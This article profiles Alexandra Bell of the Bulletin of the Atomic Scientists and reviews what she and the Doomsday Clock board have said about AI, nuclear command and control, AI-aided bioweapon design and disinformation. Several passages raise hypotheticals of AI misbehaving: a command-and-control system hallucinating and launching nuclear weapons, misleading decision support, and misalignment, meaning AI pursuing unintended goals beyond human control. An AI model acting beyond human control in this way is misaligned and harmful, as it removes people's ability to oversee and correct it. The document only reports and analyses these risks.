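# Alexandra Bell's public statements on AI, nuclear risk and the Doomsday Clock

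## Who Alexandra Bell is and how the Doomsday Clock came to include AI

Alexandra Bell is an American arms control specialist and former diplomat. Since February 2025 she has led the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit media organisation that covers man-made threats to human survival and runs the Doomsday Clock. The Clock symbolises how close experts think humanity is to destroying itself with its own technologies, with midnight representing catastrophe. Once a year the Bulletin's panel of experts, the Science and Security Board, sets the hands and publishes its reasons in a Clock statement.

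When the Clock first appeared in 1947, it represented the danger of nuclear war alone. The board now also considers climate change, biological threats and "disruptive technologies", the Bulletin's heading for AI and other new technologies that can create or worsen global dangers. Bell spent her career on nuclear policy before she took the job, and most of her statements about AI approach it from that background.

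### From New START to the Bulletin

Bell comes from Tuxedo, North Carolina, as the Hendersonville Lightning reported in *New keeper of atomic Doomsday Clock is an EHHS grad from Tuxedo*. She studied peace, war and defence at the University of North Carolina, served in the Peace Corps in Jamaica from 2001 to 2003, and earned a master's degree in international affairs at the New School in New York. According to the Women's Media Center's profile, *Alexandra Bell*, she then worked on nuclear policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, and the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation, before joining the State Department in 2010.

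There she helped secure ratification of New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to *Committee on International Security and Arms Control*, the National Academies' list of biographies for a committee on which Bell also sits. The treaty expired in February 2026, a year into her time at the Bulletin.

Bell left government in 2017 and spent four years as senior policy director at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, and at the Council for a Livable World. She returned to government as a deputy assistant secretary of state on 20 January 2021, the day Joe Biden took office. The date comes from a State Department note reproduced by OpenSanctions. She managed two offices, one for strategic stability and deterrence and one for multilateral and nuclear affairs.

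For the last two years of the Biden administration she also led the US delegation to the P5 Process, where the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain discuss their progress on nuclear disarmament. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises these five as nuclear powers. Under it, they promise to work towards getting rid of their nuclear weapons, and the other members agree not to have any. In early 2025 the Process was the only forum in which Washington, Beijing and Moscow talked about reducing nuclear risk, according to *It's 89 Seconds Until Doomsday and Her First Day on the Job*, a New York Times interview that Portside reposted. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted calls for the five to also discuss the use of AI in nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and machines that detect attacks and give or carry out orders to use nuclear weapons.

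### What Bell said about AI in office

Bell's public record on AI therefore begins before she joined the Bulletin. On 25 July 2024 she spoke in Geneva at a side event to a preparatory meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The European Leadership Network and the German foreign ministry hosted the event to discuss proposed guardrails for new technologies in nuclear decision-making.

In *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*, Bell (2024) said responsible uses of AI could make the world more stable, for instance by giving decision makers high-quality information or providing new ways to verify arms control agreements. She also discussed the risks of miscalculation and escalation, and cited a 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions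 to use nuclear weapons. Bell called this a "clear red line" for AI and automation, and said the United States had encouraged China and Russia to make the same commitment.

The word "informing" matters because it appears to extend the three-country pledge to the minutes before a launch decision. In those minutes, leaders may rely on decision support, the use of AI to analyse a crisis for them without letting it decide whether to launch. A promise that a person will make the final decision would not cover this use. Yet Bell's first example of a benefit of AI was better information for leaders. The two positions are compatible if people stay in charge of the analysis as well as the order, but she did not say in Geneva how much human involvement would be enough.

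Bell was frank that the diplomacy had stalled. In 2023 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had put four proposals to the other nuclear powers:

- crisis communication channels between the five capitals;
- a system for notifying one another of missile launches;
- openness about nuclear policy, doctrine and budgets;
- a "human-in-the-loop" for nuclear command and control.

The five had not agreed to move forward on them. Bell led the US delegation at the time, so this was a disappointment in her own negotiations, and she added that "we do not have time to lose here". She also described a step a government could take alone, the Failsafe review. Congress had ordered this independent study of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons and related systems partly because of new technologies. Bell expected its findings to guide investments and policies to prevent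 unauthorised or accidental nuclear use.

All of this was department policy. Paul Dean, a senior official in the same bureau, had made the same appeal to China and Russia two months earlier, The Independent reported in *AI must not be allowed to control nuclear weapons*. The Geneva speech shows what Bell's job required her to argue in public, but it is weaker evidence of how much AI worried her personally or how she would have ranked it against other dangers.

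In November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). This met part of Bell's request to Beijing, but the agreement as Shanahan describes it is narrower than the pledge she had asked China to match, because it concerns the launch itself and does not mention the steps that inform the decision.

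### How the board sets the Clock

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the University of Chicago who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin in 1945. In 1947 it grew from a newsletter into a magazine, and its June cover showed a clock by the artist Martyl Langsdorf, set to seven minutes to midnight.

For a long time Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, alone decided where the Clock's hands should go. He talked constantly with scientists and experts in many countries and explained his decisions in the magazine. When he died in 1973, the board took over, according to an explainer by Kennette Benedict, a former head of the Bulletin, that Transcend reposted. The board took its present form in 2008, when a vote split the old board of directors into a governing board, which oversees the organisation, and the Science and Security Board, as the Bulletin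 of the Atomic Scientists explains in *Science and Security Board*.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) lists seventeen members, including physicists, climate scientists, specialists in biological threats, former nuclear officials and a retired air force general. Daniel Holz, a physicist at the University of Chicago, is the chair. Before each setting of the clock, the members consult a separate Board of Sponsors, which included eight Nobel laureates in January 2026.

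The board meets in June and November and announces any change in January. Rachel Bronson, Bell's predecessor, told CNN (2018) that the members try to judge whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than it was a year ago, and than it has been over the whole life of the Clock.

Both questions call for comparisons, and neither has a numerical answer. Bronson told The Walrus, in *The Doomsday Clock*, that nobody gets the time by feeding data into a computer. Benedict (2017), in *The Doomsday Clockwork*, calls the Clock a metaphor and likens the board to a doctor who makes a diagnosis from test results and from what no test can measure. So 85 seconds is not a probability, and no rule converts it into one. The board writes that the probability of disaster is rising but doesn't put a figure on it. The Clock also doesn't follow events as they happen. The hands stayed at seven minutes to midnight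 from 1960 through the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, then moved back to twelve minutes in 1963 because of a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

Bell runs the Bulletin, which includes managing the Clock, and her job gives her an *ex officio* seat on the board that sets it. David Kuhlman, who chairs the governing board, also has an *ex officio* seat, but his entry in the 2026 list adds that he "does not set the Doomsday Clock". Bell's entry has no such exception, which suggests that she takes part in the decision, though the Bulletin does not say whether she votes. The "we" in a Clock statement refers to the whole panel, so the statement's sentences about AI are not quotations from Bell.

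### From nuclear weapons to AI

According to Lifehacker's *How the Doomsday Clock Works* (2018), the Clock tracked only nuclear danger until 2007. The board added climate change that year. By 2018 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was describing its field as nuclear risk, climate change and "emerging technologies", although its *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018) still gave nuclear weapons the most prominence. In 2020 the board named online information warfare as a "threat multiplier", which makes the other dangers harder to deal with, and began giving the time to midnight in seconds.

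The Bulletin keeps a timeline with a short reason for each setting. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason in the Bulletin's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | The urgency of nuclear dangers |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | US and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | The end of the Cold War and deep cuts in nuclear arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | A "second nuclear age", with climate change alongside it |
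| 2018 | 2 minutes | Leaders' failure to address the largest threats |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear war and climate change, made worse by information warfare |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Largely the war in Ukraine |
| 2024 | 90 seconds | A continuing, unprecedented level of danger |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | A warning that each second of delay raises the risk |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Aggressive major powers and a failure of leadership |

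AI does not appear among the reasons for the Clock's setting in the right-hand column or in any other timeline entry, though the board has written about it at length in its full statements. The board brought AI into the Clock gradually, first as one of several technologies and then as something that could worsen dangers already on the list.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (January 2025) discusses AI in several places. Under biological threats, the board warned that AI had raised the risk of terrorists or governments designing weapons for which no countermeasures exist. It also blamed AI for making false information easier to spread and harder to detect, which hampers any response to nuclear war, pandemics or climate change.

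The longest passage is about war. The board cited reports of AI in targeting systems in Ukraine and of an Israeli system that drew up target lists in Gaza. It added that, according to public statements, Russia planned to bring AI into its nuclear command and control. The head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, had said that a human would always make the final decision but that AI might become part of decision-support systems. Bell had addressed the same subject in Geneva six months earlier, before she held any post at the Bulletin.

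The board was much more sceptical that AI could be an existential risk in its own right, one that could end humanity or permanently wreck civilisation. It called that possibility "highly speculative", arguing that AI can do physical harm only through a link to a device that acts on the world or through the decisions people make. The second route is broad because it includes every leader who acts on an AI system's advice. The board still expected the dangers, "existential or otherwise", to grow with each generation of models. Its example of a sophisticated model at the time was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023.

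### The change of leadership

Bell wrote none of that text. The board announced the move from 90 to 89 seconds on 28 January 2025, while Bronson still led the Bulletin, and the 2025 statement does not list Bell among the board members. She took over on 3 February from Bronson, who had held the post for a decade and stayed on as a senior advisor. The board first set the clock under Bell on 27 January 2026, when it moved the hands forward four seconds.

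Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and the author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, is on the board's 2026 member list but not the 2025 one. She was the only member in January 2026 whose main field of research was AI.

Two more appointments followed in June, announced in *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin's Science and Security Board* (2026). Lewis studies nuclear weapons in Asia and serves on the Frontier Red Team at the AI company Anthropic. Lin, a Stanford researcher on cyber conflict and AI, was returning to the board after serving from 2016 to 2025. Bell welcomed Lewis by praising his knowledge of nuclear risks and his skill with open-source intelligence, without mentioning AI. She did mention it when welcoming Lin, saying that his knowledge of nuclear risks and of disruptive technologies, "including AI", was "even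 more important as the challenges in these sectors continue to intertwine". Her first example of his work was the effect of AI on nuclear escalation.

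## What Bell and the board said about AI at the January 2026 announcement

On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Bell announced the new time at an online press conference. According to the photo captions in the Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026), she had unveiled the setting four days earlier at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington with three members of the Science and Security Board: Steve Fetter, a professor of public policy; Asha George, who heads a commission on biological defence; and Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear policy specialist. Daniel Holz, the board's chair, explained the move to the press, and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace laureate from the Philippines, gave the keynote.

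AI came up repeatedly. *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight* (Levy, 2026) listed "AI slop", a lack of safety regulation and a possible arms race in AI infrastructure among the Bulletin's concerns. Reporters mostly quoted Bell's colleagues on the subject.

### Bell's own words

In the speech, Bell said that humanity "has not made sufficient progress on the existential risks that endanger us all", according to CBS News' *"Doomsday Clock" moves to 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). She added that the risks from "nuclear weapons, climate change, and disruptive technologies are all growing". Of the lines reporters quoted from the speech, this is the closest to a mention of AI. Shapira (2026) replayed it in an interview with Holz for the online show *Doom Debates*.

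The board's heading "disruptive technologies" includes AI, conflict in space and Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system. John Mecklin, then the Bulletin's editor, called the category a "grab bag" in Salon's *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that* (2026). A listener could tell that Bell counted AI among the growing dangers, but not how much of her worry was about AI.

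Bell's other remarks were about urgency and political pressure. According to Science Japan's *"Doomsday Clock" reaches record-short "85 seconds to midnight"* (2026), she said that "the world is in more peril than ever before" and that people must demand that their leaders act. *Failure of Leadership* (Starkey, 2026), the Bulletin's press release, quotes her as saying that catastrophic risks were rising while cooperation declined. Her three sentences there don't mention AI either.

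In Reuters' *Atomic scientists set 'Doomsday Clock' closer to midnight than ever* (2026), Bell spoke mainly about nuclear weapons. She described "a global failure in leadership" and said that on nuclear risk "nothing in 2025 trended in the right direction". She cited collapsing diplomatic frameworks, the threat of new nuclear tests, and three military operations "under the shadow of nuclear weapons".

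In the story, the reporter attributes one clause about AI to Bell. In his paraphrase, she said that great-power competition undermines the cooperation needed to reduce several dangers, including "potential AI-related hazards". The sentence matches one in the Clock statement almost phrase by phrase, including "winner-takes-all great power competition", so Bell was probably repeating the board's text. This is good evidence that she endorsed the board's list of dangers, but weak evidence of what she would have chosen to say about AI herself.

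Bell may have said more about AI when reporters asked questions. 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026) covered the speeches and the question session, and quoted Fetter on President Trump's use of AI videos, but reported no answer from Bell about AI. CBS News, Levy and Science Japan don't report one either. All four accounts are selective, so they don't rule one out.

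Bell had also told 404 Media the week before that more people were reading about nuclear weapons, climate change and, in the reporter's paraphrase, "the existential risks of technology like AI". Because the wording is the reporter's and the remark was about readership, it is weak evidence that Bell disagreed with the board, which a year earlier had called the idea that AI was an existential risk in itself "highly speculative". Drupal, an open-source software project, said her 2026 keynote in Chicago would cover both the threats from AI and ways to manage them.

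### AI in nuclear decisions

Reuters attributed three worries about AI to "the scientists": its unregulated use in military systems, its potential to help create biological threats, and its role in spreading disinformation. The board explained these worries in its Clock statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), and in the longer chapters that accompany it.

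The board called military uses of AI in logistics and planning "relatively benign" in its chapter on AI, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026). It was concerned about AI in command and control, "especially in decisions to employ weapons", and most of all nuclear weapons.

A government could let an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, with no person able to refuse, or it could use AI for decision support, where the system analyses the crisis and a person decides. Governments find it fairly easy to renounce the first use. The board again cited the head of US Strategic Command, who had ruled out AI launch decisions but not decision support.

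The second use can still be dangerous if there is a false alarm. Mecklin told Salon that the main risk between the largest nuclear powers is miscalculation, in which sensors wrongly report an attack, one country responds, and the other responds to the response. He was not talking about AI, but in that situation software could combine the sensor data with intelligence reports, estimate the chance that the attack is real and perhaps set out options. If the software gave a confident but wrong estimate, a president with minutes to act would have no time to examine it. The president could then start a war over a false alarm, even though the government had kept its promise that a human would decide.

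The board wrote that "even if a human is always in the decision loop", too much dependence on "black-box systems", whose reasoning users can't inspect, "could present a serious danger". It also noted that language models still "hallucinate", meaning they produce plausible but false statements.

Slovic and Lin (2026) later gave a fuller account of the danger in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They argued that current AI could raise the risk by amplifying leaders' cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. AI could overwhelm them without hallucinating, since too many accurate reports can also stop a leader from thinking clearly. The article fits the board's warning, but it appeared in October, eight months after the announcement, so it can't show how the board reasoned in January.

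The board's recommendation was modest. It asked the United States, Russia and China to hold talks on "meaningful guidelines" for AI in their militaries, particularly in nuclear command and control, but did not say what the guidelines should contain. The 2022 pledge that Bell had promoted in Geneva was more specific, because it required human involvement in informing a nuclear decision as well as in carrying it out. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) reported in *AI for peace* that an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders, meeting at the Vatican in July 2026, warned that the "AI-nuke nexus" was rapidly eroding human control.

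### Help in making biological weapons

The board worried that AI could help people design new pathogens and get old ones more easily. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The biosecurity outlook* (2026), it pointed to tools that design proteins, including harmful ones, and to genome language models, which learn patterns in genetic code much as chatbots learn patterns in text. The board wrote that these models "can design novel functional viruses".

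To turn a design into a weapon, someone still has to make the organism and spread it. But the board saw few safeguards against misuse and thought surprise "strongly favors malicious actors", who choose what to build and when to release it, while defenders may have no vaccine or treatment for an organism they have never seen. It added that companies have little incentive to put safety measures first. The virus example had become more pressing by September. Guerra (2026) wrote in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists had recently shown that AI can be used to produce novel viruses, and called for layered defences before the capability advances further.

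AI was only part of the board's case here. The board said that the decline of US public health capacity was "perhaps of most immediate concern", and it gave as much space to "mirror life", proposed synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which natural immune systems might fail to control. These dangers add to one another, because a country that has cut its disease surveillance will be slower to notice any new pathogen, whether a person or an AI designed it.

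The board recommended international agreements and national regulations to reduce the chance of AI-made biological threats, with governments and industry working together to impose "meaningful measures". It also asked governments to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention and to restore public health funding and surveillance to 2024 levels. Restoring funding and surveillance is the most concrete of these steps, and would help against a natural outbreak as much as an engineered one.

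### Disinformation

AI-made falsehoods would cause harm less directly. Language models can write persuasive text cheaply, and deepfakes, realistic but fabricated videos, can show events that never happened. As in 2025, the board feared that people who cannot agree on what is happening cannot hold the "fact-based public discussions" needed to act on the other threats.

As examples, the board cited AI-generated videos that Trump had shared about the "medbed", a supposed new form of health care from a conspiracy theory, and deepfakes that Russia and China had used in their own campaigns. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), the chapter on nuclear risk, also described disinformation alongside nuclear brinkmanship in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. The board did not say that AI had produced that disinformation. Still,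 the case suggests that a convincing fake could mislead a government during a crisis, a faster route to disaster than the slow decay of public debate.

Ressa focused her keynote on disinformation. She spoke of an "information Armageddon" and called it "the crisis beneath all crises". She also told the briefing that a chatbot is "nothing but a probabilistic machine" and that none of this technology is "anchored in facts". Language models do predict likely words, but the second claim is too sweeping because many chatbots now also search for sources.

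The speakers stressed disinformation heavily, but the board proposed little to address it. None of the four recommendations in the main statement deals with it, and the chapter on AI calls for "appropriate governance of AI and social media platforms" without elaborating.

### Who made which claim

News reports often ran these claims together under the name of the Bulletin or "the scientists". This is how the main ones divide:

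| Claim | Who made it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from "disruptive technologies" are growing | Bell, in the speech | Shapira |
| Rivalry between major powers hampers work on "potential AI-related hazards" | Bell, as paraphrased by a reporter | Reuters |
| Relying too heavily on black-box systems is dangerous even if a human decides | Clock statement | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |
| AI could help design pathogens against which people have no defence | Clock statement | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |
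| AI is "supercharging" disinformation | Holz; the Clock statement is similar | CBS News |
| Trump takes a "damn the torpedoes" approach to AI | Fetter | Starkey |
| AI and biology are "increasingly convergent" | George | Starkey |
| Chatbots are not "anchored in facts" | Ressa | Reuters |

Fetter complained that Trump had revoked President Biden's AI safety initiative and "banned states from crafting their own AI regulation". The board's text mentioned only the revoked order. "Banned" may be too strong, because a few weeks later Holz cited New York's RAISE Act and similar measures in California as examples of AI regulation.

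The board did not name misalignment, the possibility that an advanced AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and that nobody can stop it, so the table does not include it. When Shapira pressed Holz on this in February, Holz said that "we may not explicitly list it", but that the board does discuss misalignment and that it is one reason the board calls AI a growing concern. Asked for his own estimate of the chance of catastrophe from uncontrollable AI by 2050, he said ten or perhaps twenty per cent, with large uncertainty.

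That is a startling figure from the chair of the board, and nobody could have guessed it from the Clock statement. Holz was giving his personal view, not speaking for the board, and we can't infer from it what Bell would have answered.

### What four seconds can show about AI

Some coverage connected the new time directly to AI. The headline of Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) linked the move to "unregulated AI" and mirror life, although the article began with nuclear escalation. The new time is not evidence that AI caused the move, or any particular part of it.

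Suppose, generously, that the board had added up a separate change for each danger. Call the seconds due to nuclear weapons *n*, climate change *c*, biological threats *b* and AI *a*. Then:

*n* + *c* + *b* + *a* = 4

The board publishes only the total change, not how much each of the four dangers contributed. Nuclear weapons could account for all four seconds and AI for none, or AI could account for three and nuclear weapons for one. AI could even account for six, if the board thought other dangers had eased by two.

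The board does not add up seconds in this way. Holz told Shapira that "there's no math involved". He has been trying to write his own "doomsday equation", and has found that each risk looks moderate on its own, but the total changes radically once he lets the risks affect one another. He gave the example of an AI system in command and control that hallucinates and launches nuclear weapons, and asked, "Is that because of nuclear weapons or is that because of AI?" There is no natural way to divide the blame, so it may be impossible, even in principle, to say how many of the four seconds are due to AI.

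The people involved also describe the weighting slightly differently. Holz said of the dangers that "we treat them all equally". Mecklin, who edited the statement, told Salon that the board chose 85 seconds "in significant part" because it saw nuclear risk as extreme. Both can be true if the board takes every danger seriously but thought nuclear risk had worsened most in 2025. Either way, readers have to consult the statement to learn what the board thinks about AI, because they can't infer it from the clock's time alone.

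### The charge that the Clock exaggerates

Critics object more fundamentally that the Clock overstates danger in general. In The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026), the sociologist Anne Hendershott argued that the board lets hostility to Trump determine where it sets the hands. She wrote that the Clock should have moved away from midnight because US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had set back the country's programme. She also cited a complaint from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the board moved the hands forward in 2020, partly over North Korea, but not in 2016, when North Korea tested two nuclear devices. She concluded that a clock that always points to doom eventually becomes uninformative.

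Hendershott's Iran example is weaker than it looks, because the board did consider the strikes. It said it was unclear whether they had constrained Iran or persuaded it to pursue a bomb in secret. Hendershott can weigh that differently. Her complaint about consistency is harder to answer, because the board publishes no rule that outsiders could use to check whether its decisions are consistent from year to year.

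An earlier article in UnHerd, written while the Clock stood at 90 seconds and before Bell took over, similarly argued that the Clock is "predisposed to inflating nearly all threats". As an example, it claimed that the board's response to India's 1998 nuclear tests implied that the world had become over a third more dangerous. That treats minutes as a measure of risk, which they are not. By the same arithmetic, the world of 2026 would be twelve times as dangerous as that of 1991, when the Clock stood at seventeen minutes, and the board has never claimed that.

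Joseph Cirincione, a veteran nuclear policy expert, wants to keep the Clock but told 404 Media that so close to midnight "you're afraid the metric loses its power". When the reporter asked Bell how close the hands could get before the metaphor stopped working, she said, "I hope we never have to find out", and later, "We go until midnight."

Bell mainly defends the Clock as an effective way to communicate. She asked 404 Media whether a plain statement from a group of scientists would have "the same global reach". In UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), she called it "a metaphor for the amount of danger that we're in" and a call to action. Mecklin likewise told Salon that it is "not a scientific calculation" but reaches tens of millions of people or more. This is a fair response to the charge that the Clock is a gimmick, but not to the charge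 that it exaggerates, since an inaccurate warning can reach just as many people as an accurate one.

Bell came closer to answering that charge in May, in *A New Nuclear Age* (Roberts, 2026), an article from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that funds the Bulletin. She told Roberts that people often ask her whether things weren't worse during the Cuban Missile Crisis. She said that a "commensurate effort among leaders to reduce nuclear threats" followed the crisis, and that such "sustained leadership to reduce nuclear risk is almost completely absent" now. She did not claim that 2026 was more frightening than October 1962.

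In her reply, Bell treats the Clock as a measure of whether governments are doing anything to reduce the danger, while the critic is thinking of how close the world came to war in a particular week. On her account, the hands can stand closer to midnight in 2026 than they did in 1962, even if the worst day of 1962 was more dangerous than any day since.

The reply was entirely about nuclear weapons. The same article's discussion of AI in nuclear decisions comes from Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. Panda said that nuclear states broadly agree that AI should not decide when to use the weapons, and that a "riskier set of conversations" is beginning about decision support. He asked whether leaders in a crisis should receive assessments of what is happening from an AI system at all.

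## What Bell says about AI in interviews and signed articles

Bell ranks the dangers more plainly in interviews than at Clock announcements, and she puts nuclear weapons first. She mentions AI briefly, usually as something that overlaps with the nuclear problem. Her signed articles from late 2025 are mostly about nuclear weapons and international cooperation.

### The argument in the New York Times

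In the week before Bell took over the Bulletin, Katrina Miller of the New York Times interviewed her. The paper published an edited version on 3 February 2025, and Portside reposted it. Miller's introduction named AI among the human-made risks behind the Clock, but none of the published questions was about AI.

Miller suggested that most people now fear climate change more than nuclear weapons. Bell agreed that younger people think less about the nuclear threat, but said that "the nuclear issue is a matter of minutes". She said an American or Russian long-range missile can hit any target on Earth in about 33 minutes, and that "if we get the nuclear problem wrong, nothing else matters".

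Her first reason is that nuclear war would happen too fast for anyone to correct a mistake once the missiles have launched, whereas climate change, which Bell called "a longer-term problem", gives governments years to change course. Her second reason is that a large nuclear war would wreck the societies that have to solve every other problem and undo any progress on them. Bell made the same point about nuclear weapons to the Chicago Sun-Times in October 2025.

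Bell said people should be thinking about climate change and nuclear weapons "at the same time". Climate change could drive mass migration, she said, which would raise tension between countries. She said nuclear war becomes more likely if more of those countries have nuclear weapons.

Bell also brought up AI in the interview when Miller asked how nuclear risk today differs from the past. She said nuclear experts would not find the solutions alone this time. They would have to talk with "experts in A.I., quantum, biotechnology and climate change", because the risks overlap and "require coordination we haven't quite mastered yet".

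Bell explained how climate change could lead to nuclear war, but not how AI could. She said that nuclear specialists need AI specialists without saying what for. Her speech in Geneva six months earlier was more specific and covered the information that reaches leaders and the verification of treaties. An edited newspaper interview leaves little room for such detail, and Miller did not ask for it.

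### Nuclear risk as "the most dangerous"

In another 2025 interview, *Raising Awareness and Building Community is Key to Reducing Nuclear Threat*, Bell told her former employer Ploughshares outright, "I personally believe that the nuclear risk is the most dangerous," citing "the speed and scope of devastation that would occur". She added that people should not take their eyes off the other threats.

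Bell used the word "personally", and Holz has said that the Science and Security Board treats all the dangers equally, so this ranking is Bell's own and not the Bulletin's official one.

She also said more about AI than she had to Miller, though still only one sentence. She called its arrival "a change in the security environment" that people can use "both for good and bad". Earlier in the conversation she had called the dawn of the nuclear age "a massive change in the security environment". The similar wording suggests she thinks AI, like the bomb, alters relations between states, though it may just be a habit of speech from the State Department.

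Bell told Ploughshares that climate change affects nuclear risks and biosecurity, while "emerging and disruptive technologies affect everything". Taken literally, this means technology has a wider reach than any other danger she named. AI could therefore matter a great deal in her view even though she ranks nuclear risk higher, since something can worsen many dangers without being the worst of them.

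### Podcasts and public events

Bell was the guest on the last episode of *The Nuclear Threshold*, The Burn Bag Podcast's series on nuclear weapons. According to the programme's description, she discussed the collapse of Cold War treaties, whether deterrence still works when politics is volatile, and how scientists can cooperate when governments will not. She called for "fearless diplomacy" and said that public engagement has always been the catalyst for major progress on nuclear issues. The description mentions neither AI nor disinformation, so AI was not a main theme, though she may have mentioned it in passing.

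AI was the main theme of two Bulletin events that autumn. On 22 October 2025 Bell spoke at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' online discussion *Your Data and Your Truth in the AI Era* (2025). The other speakers were Melanie Mitchell, the AI researcher on the board; Michael Chertoff, a former US homeland security secretary; and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, supported the event.

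In the invitation, the organisers asked whether AI can "safeguard truth" or will diminish it further. They warned of fabricated stories, and of advertisements that use decades of marketing and surveillance data to adapt to a person's changing opinions. The invitation does not show what Bell said on the day.

Three weeks later, at the Bulletin's annual event, Bell and the editor John Mecklin held conversations with two AI experts, according to a December newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The experts were Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Bell's part in both events shows that she wants the Bulletin to host arguments about AI, but not which arguments persuade her.

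Some reports that discuss AI quote Bell on other subjects. *How to avoid nuclear war in an era of AI and misinformation*, a feature reposted by Globeistan, quotes her as saying that the world is at "a reckoning point" eighty years into the nuclear age. The warning just before the quotation, that AI could "bring uncertainty to military decision-making", is the reporter's, not Bell's.

### The signed articles

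In October 2025, Bell and former California governor Jerry Brown wrote an opinion article for the Los Angeles Times about the nuclear-crisis film *A House of Dynamite*. The film gives a fictional US president and his team eighteen minutes to deliberate, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The film's subject fits Bell's argument about speed. The film's president complains that he and his team spent more time on a Supreme Court nomination than on what to do in a nuclear attack.

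Bell's longer article in the Bulletin, "Eighty years and 89 seconds: It's time to fight against midnight", appeared in the magazine's anniversary issue that December. The Bulletin's summary, repeated in a January newsletter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), gives the article's argument as "every nuclear challenge is trending in the wrong direction" and does not mention AI. Bell used almost the same phrase to reporters at the Clock announcement three weeks later.

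The assignment probably explains why the summary of Bell's article doesn't mention AI. Mecklin (2025), in *Introduction*, wrote that the magazine had asked experts in nuclear weapons and nuclear energy what people should worry about and how they could reduce the danger. Bell was one of four. The issue's contents page, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *December 2025* (2025), lists other articles on AI. One, in the nuclear section, discussed how abundant but noisy data could mislead governments in a crisis. Another, "Stopping the Clock on catastrophic AI risk", called for independent voices on the technology and said the Bulletin was well placed to be one. Since AI had its own articles, the editor had little reason to want it in Bell's as well, so its absence from the summary is weak evidence about her priorities.

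Bell's critique of President Trump's National Security Strategy is better evidence, because a national strategy covers every kind of danger and she could choose which to stress. She argued that the strategy justified isolationism and almost entirely ignored existential risks, according to a 15 December newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). She wrote that a world in which every country pursues only its narrow self-interest "is the quickest way to make sure the Doomsday Clock strikes ...", which implies that her remedy is cooperation between governments.

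Neither the newsletter's summary nor its quotation mentions AI, but the strategy says that AI "will decide the future", as AI Frontiers noted. Bell's objection to narrow self-interest would apply equally well to an AI race in which each government fears that restraint will leave it behind, but nothing in the summary indicates that she extended her argument this way.

### Speed and scope are not probability

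People who compare risks usually ask both how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. A simple measure multiplies the two:

risk = probability × harm

Bell uses "scope" to refer to harm and "speed" to refer to how quickly that harm would arrive once it had begun. Neither term refers to probability, and in these interviews she does not estimate how likely nuclear war is or compare its likelihood with that of an AI catastrophe.

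Similarly, "nothing else matters" is true of nuclear war on the scale Bell has in mind, but also of anything else that could end civilisation. If people lost control of an AI system and it destroyed human society, arms control treaties would not matter either. So the phrase supports ranking nuclear war among the worst dangers, but not above all the others.

Whether AI belongs in that group is disputed. Bell's predecessor, Rachel Bronson, said in 2024 that "we're not yet convinced that it's existential", in remarks that Shapira linked to from his interview with Holz. Later evidence of expert opinion supports including it. In October 2026, Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reported on a *Lancet* study that named malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century, and said that the likelihood of each remained low.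 Malicious use means that people deliberately use AI against others, so the study does not settle how nuclear war compares with AI that escapes human control.

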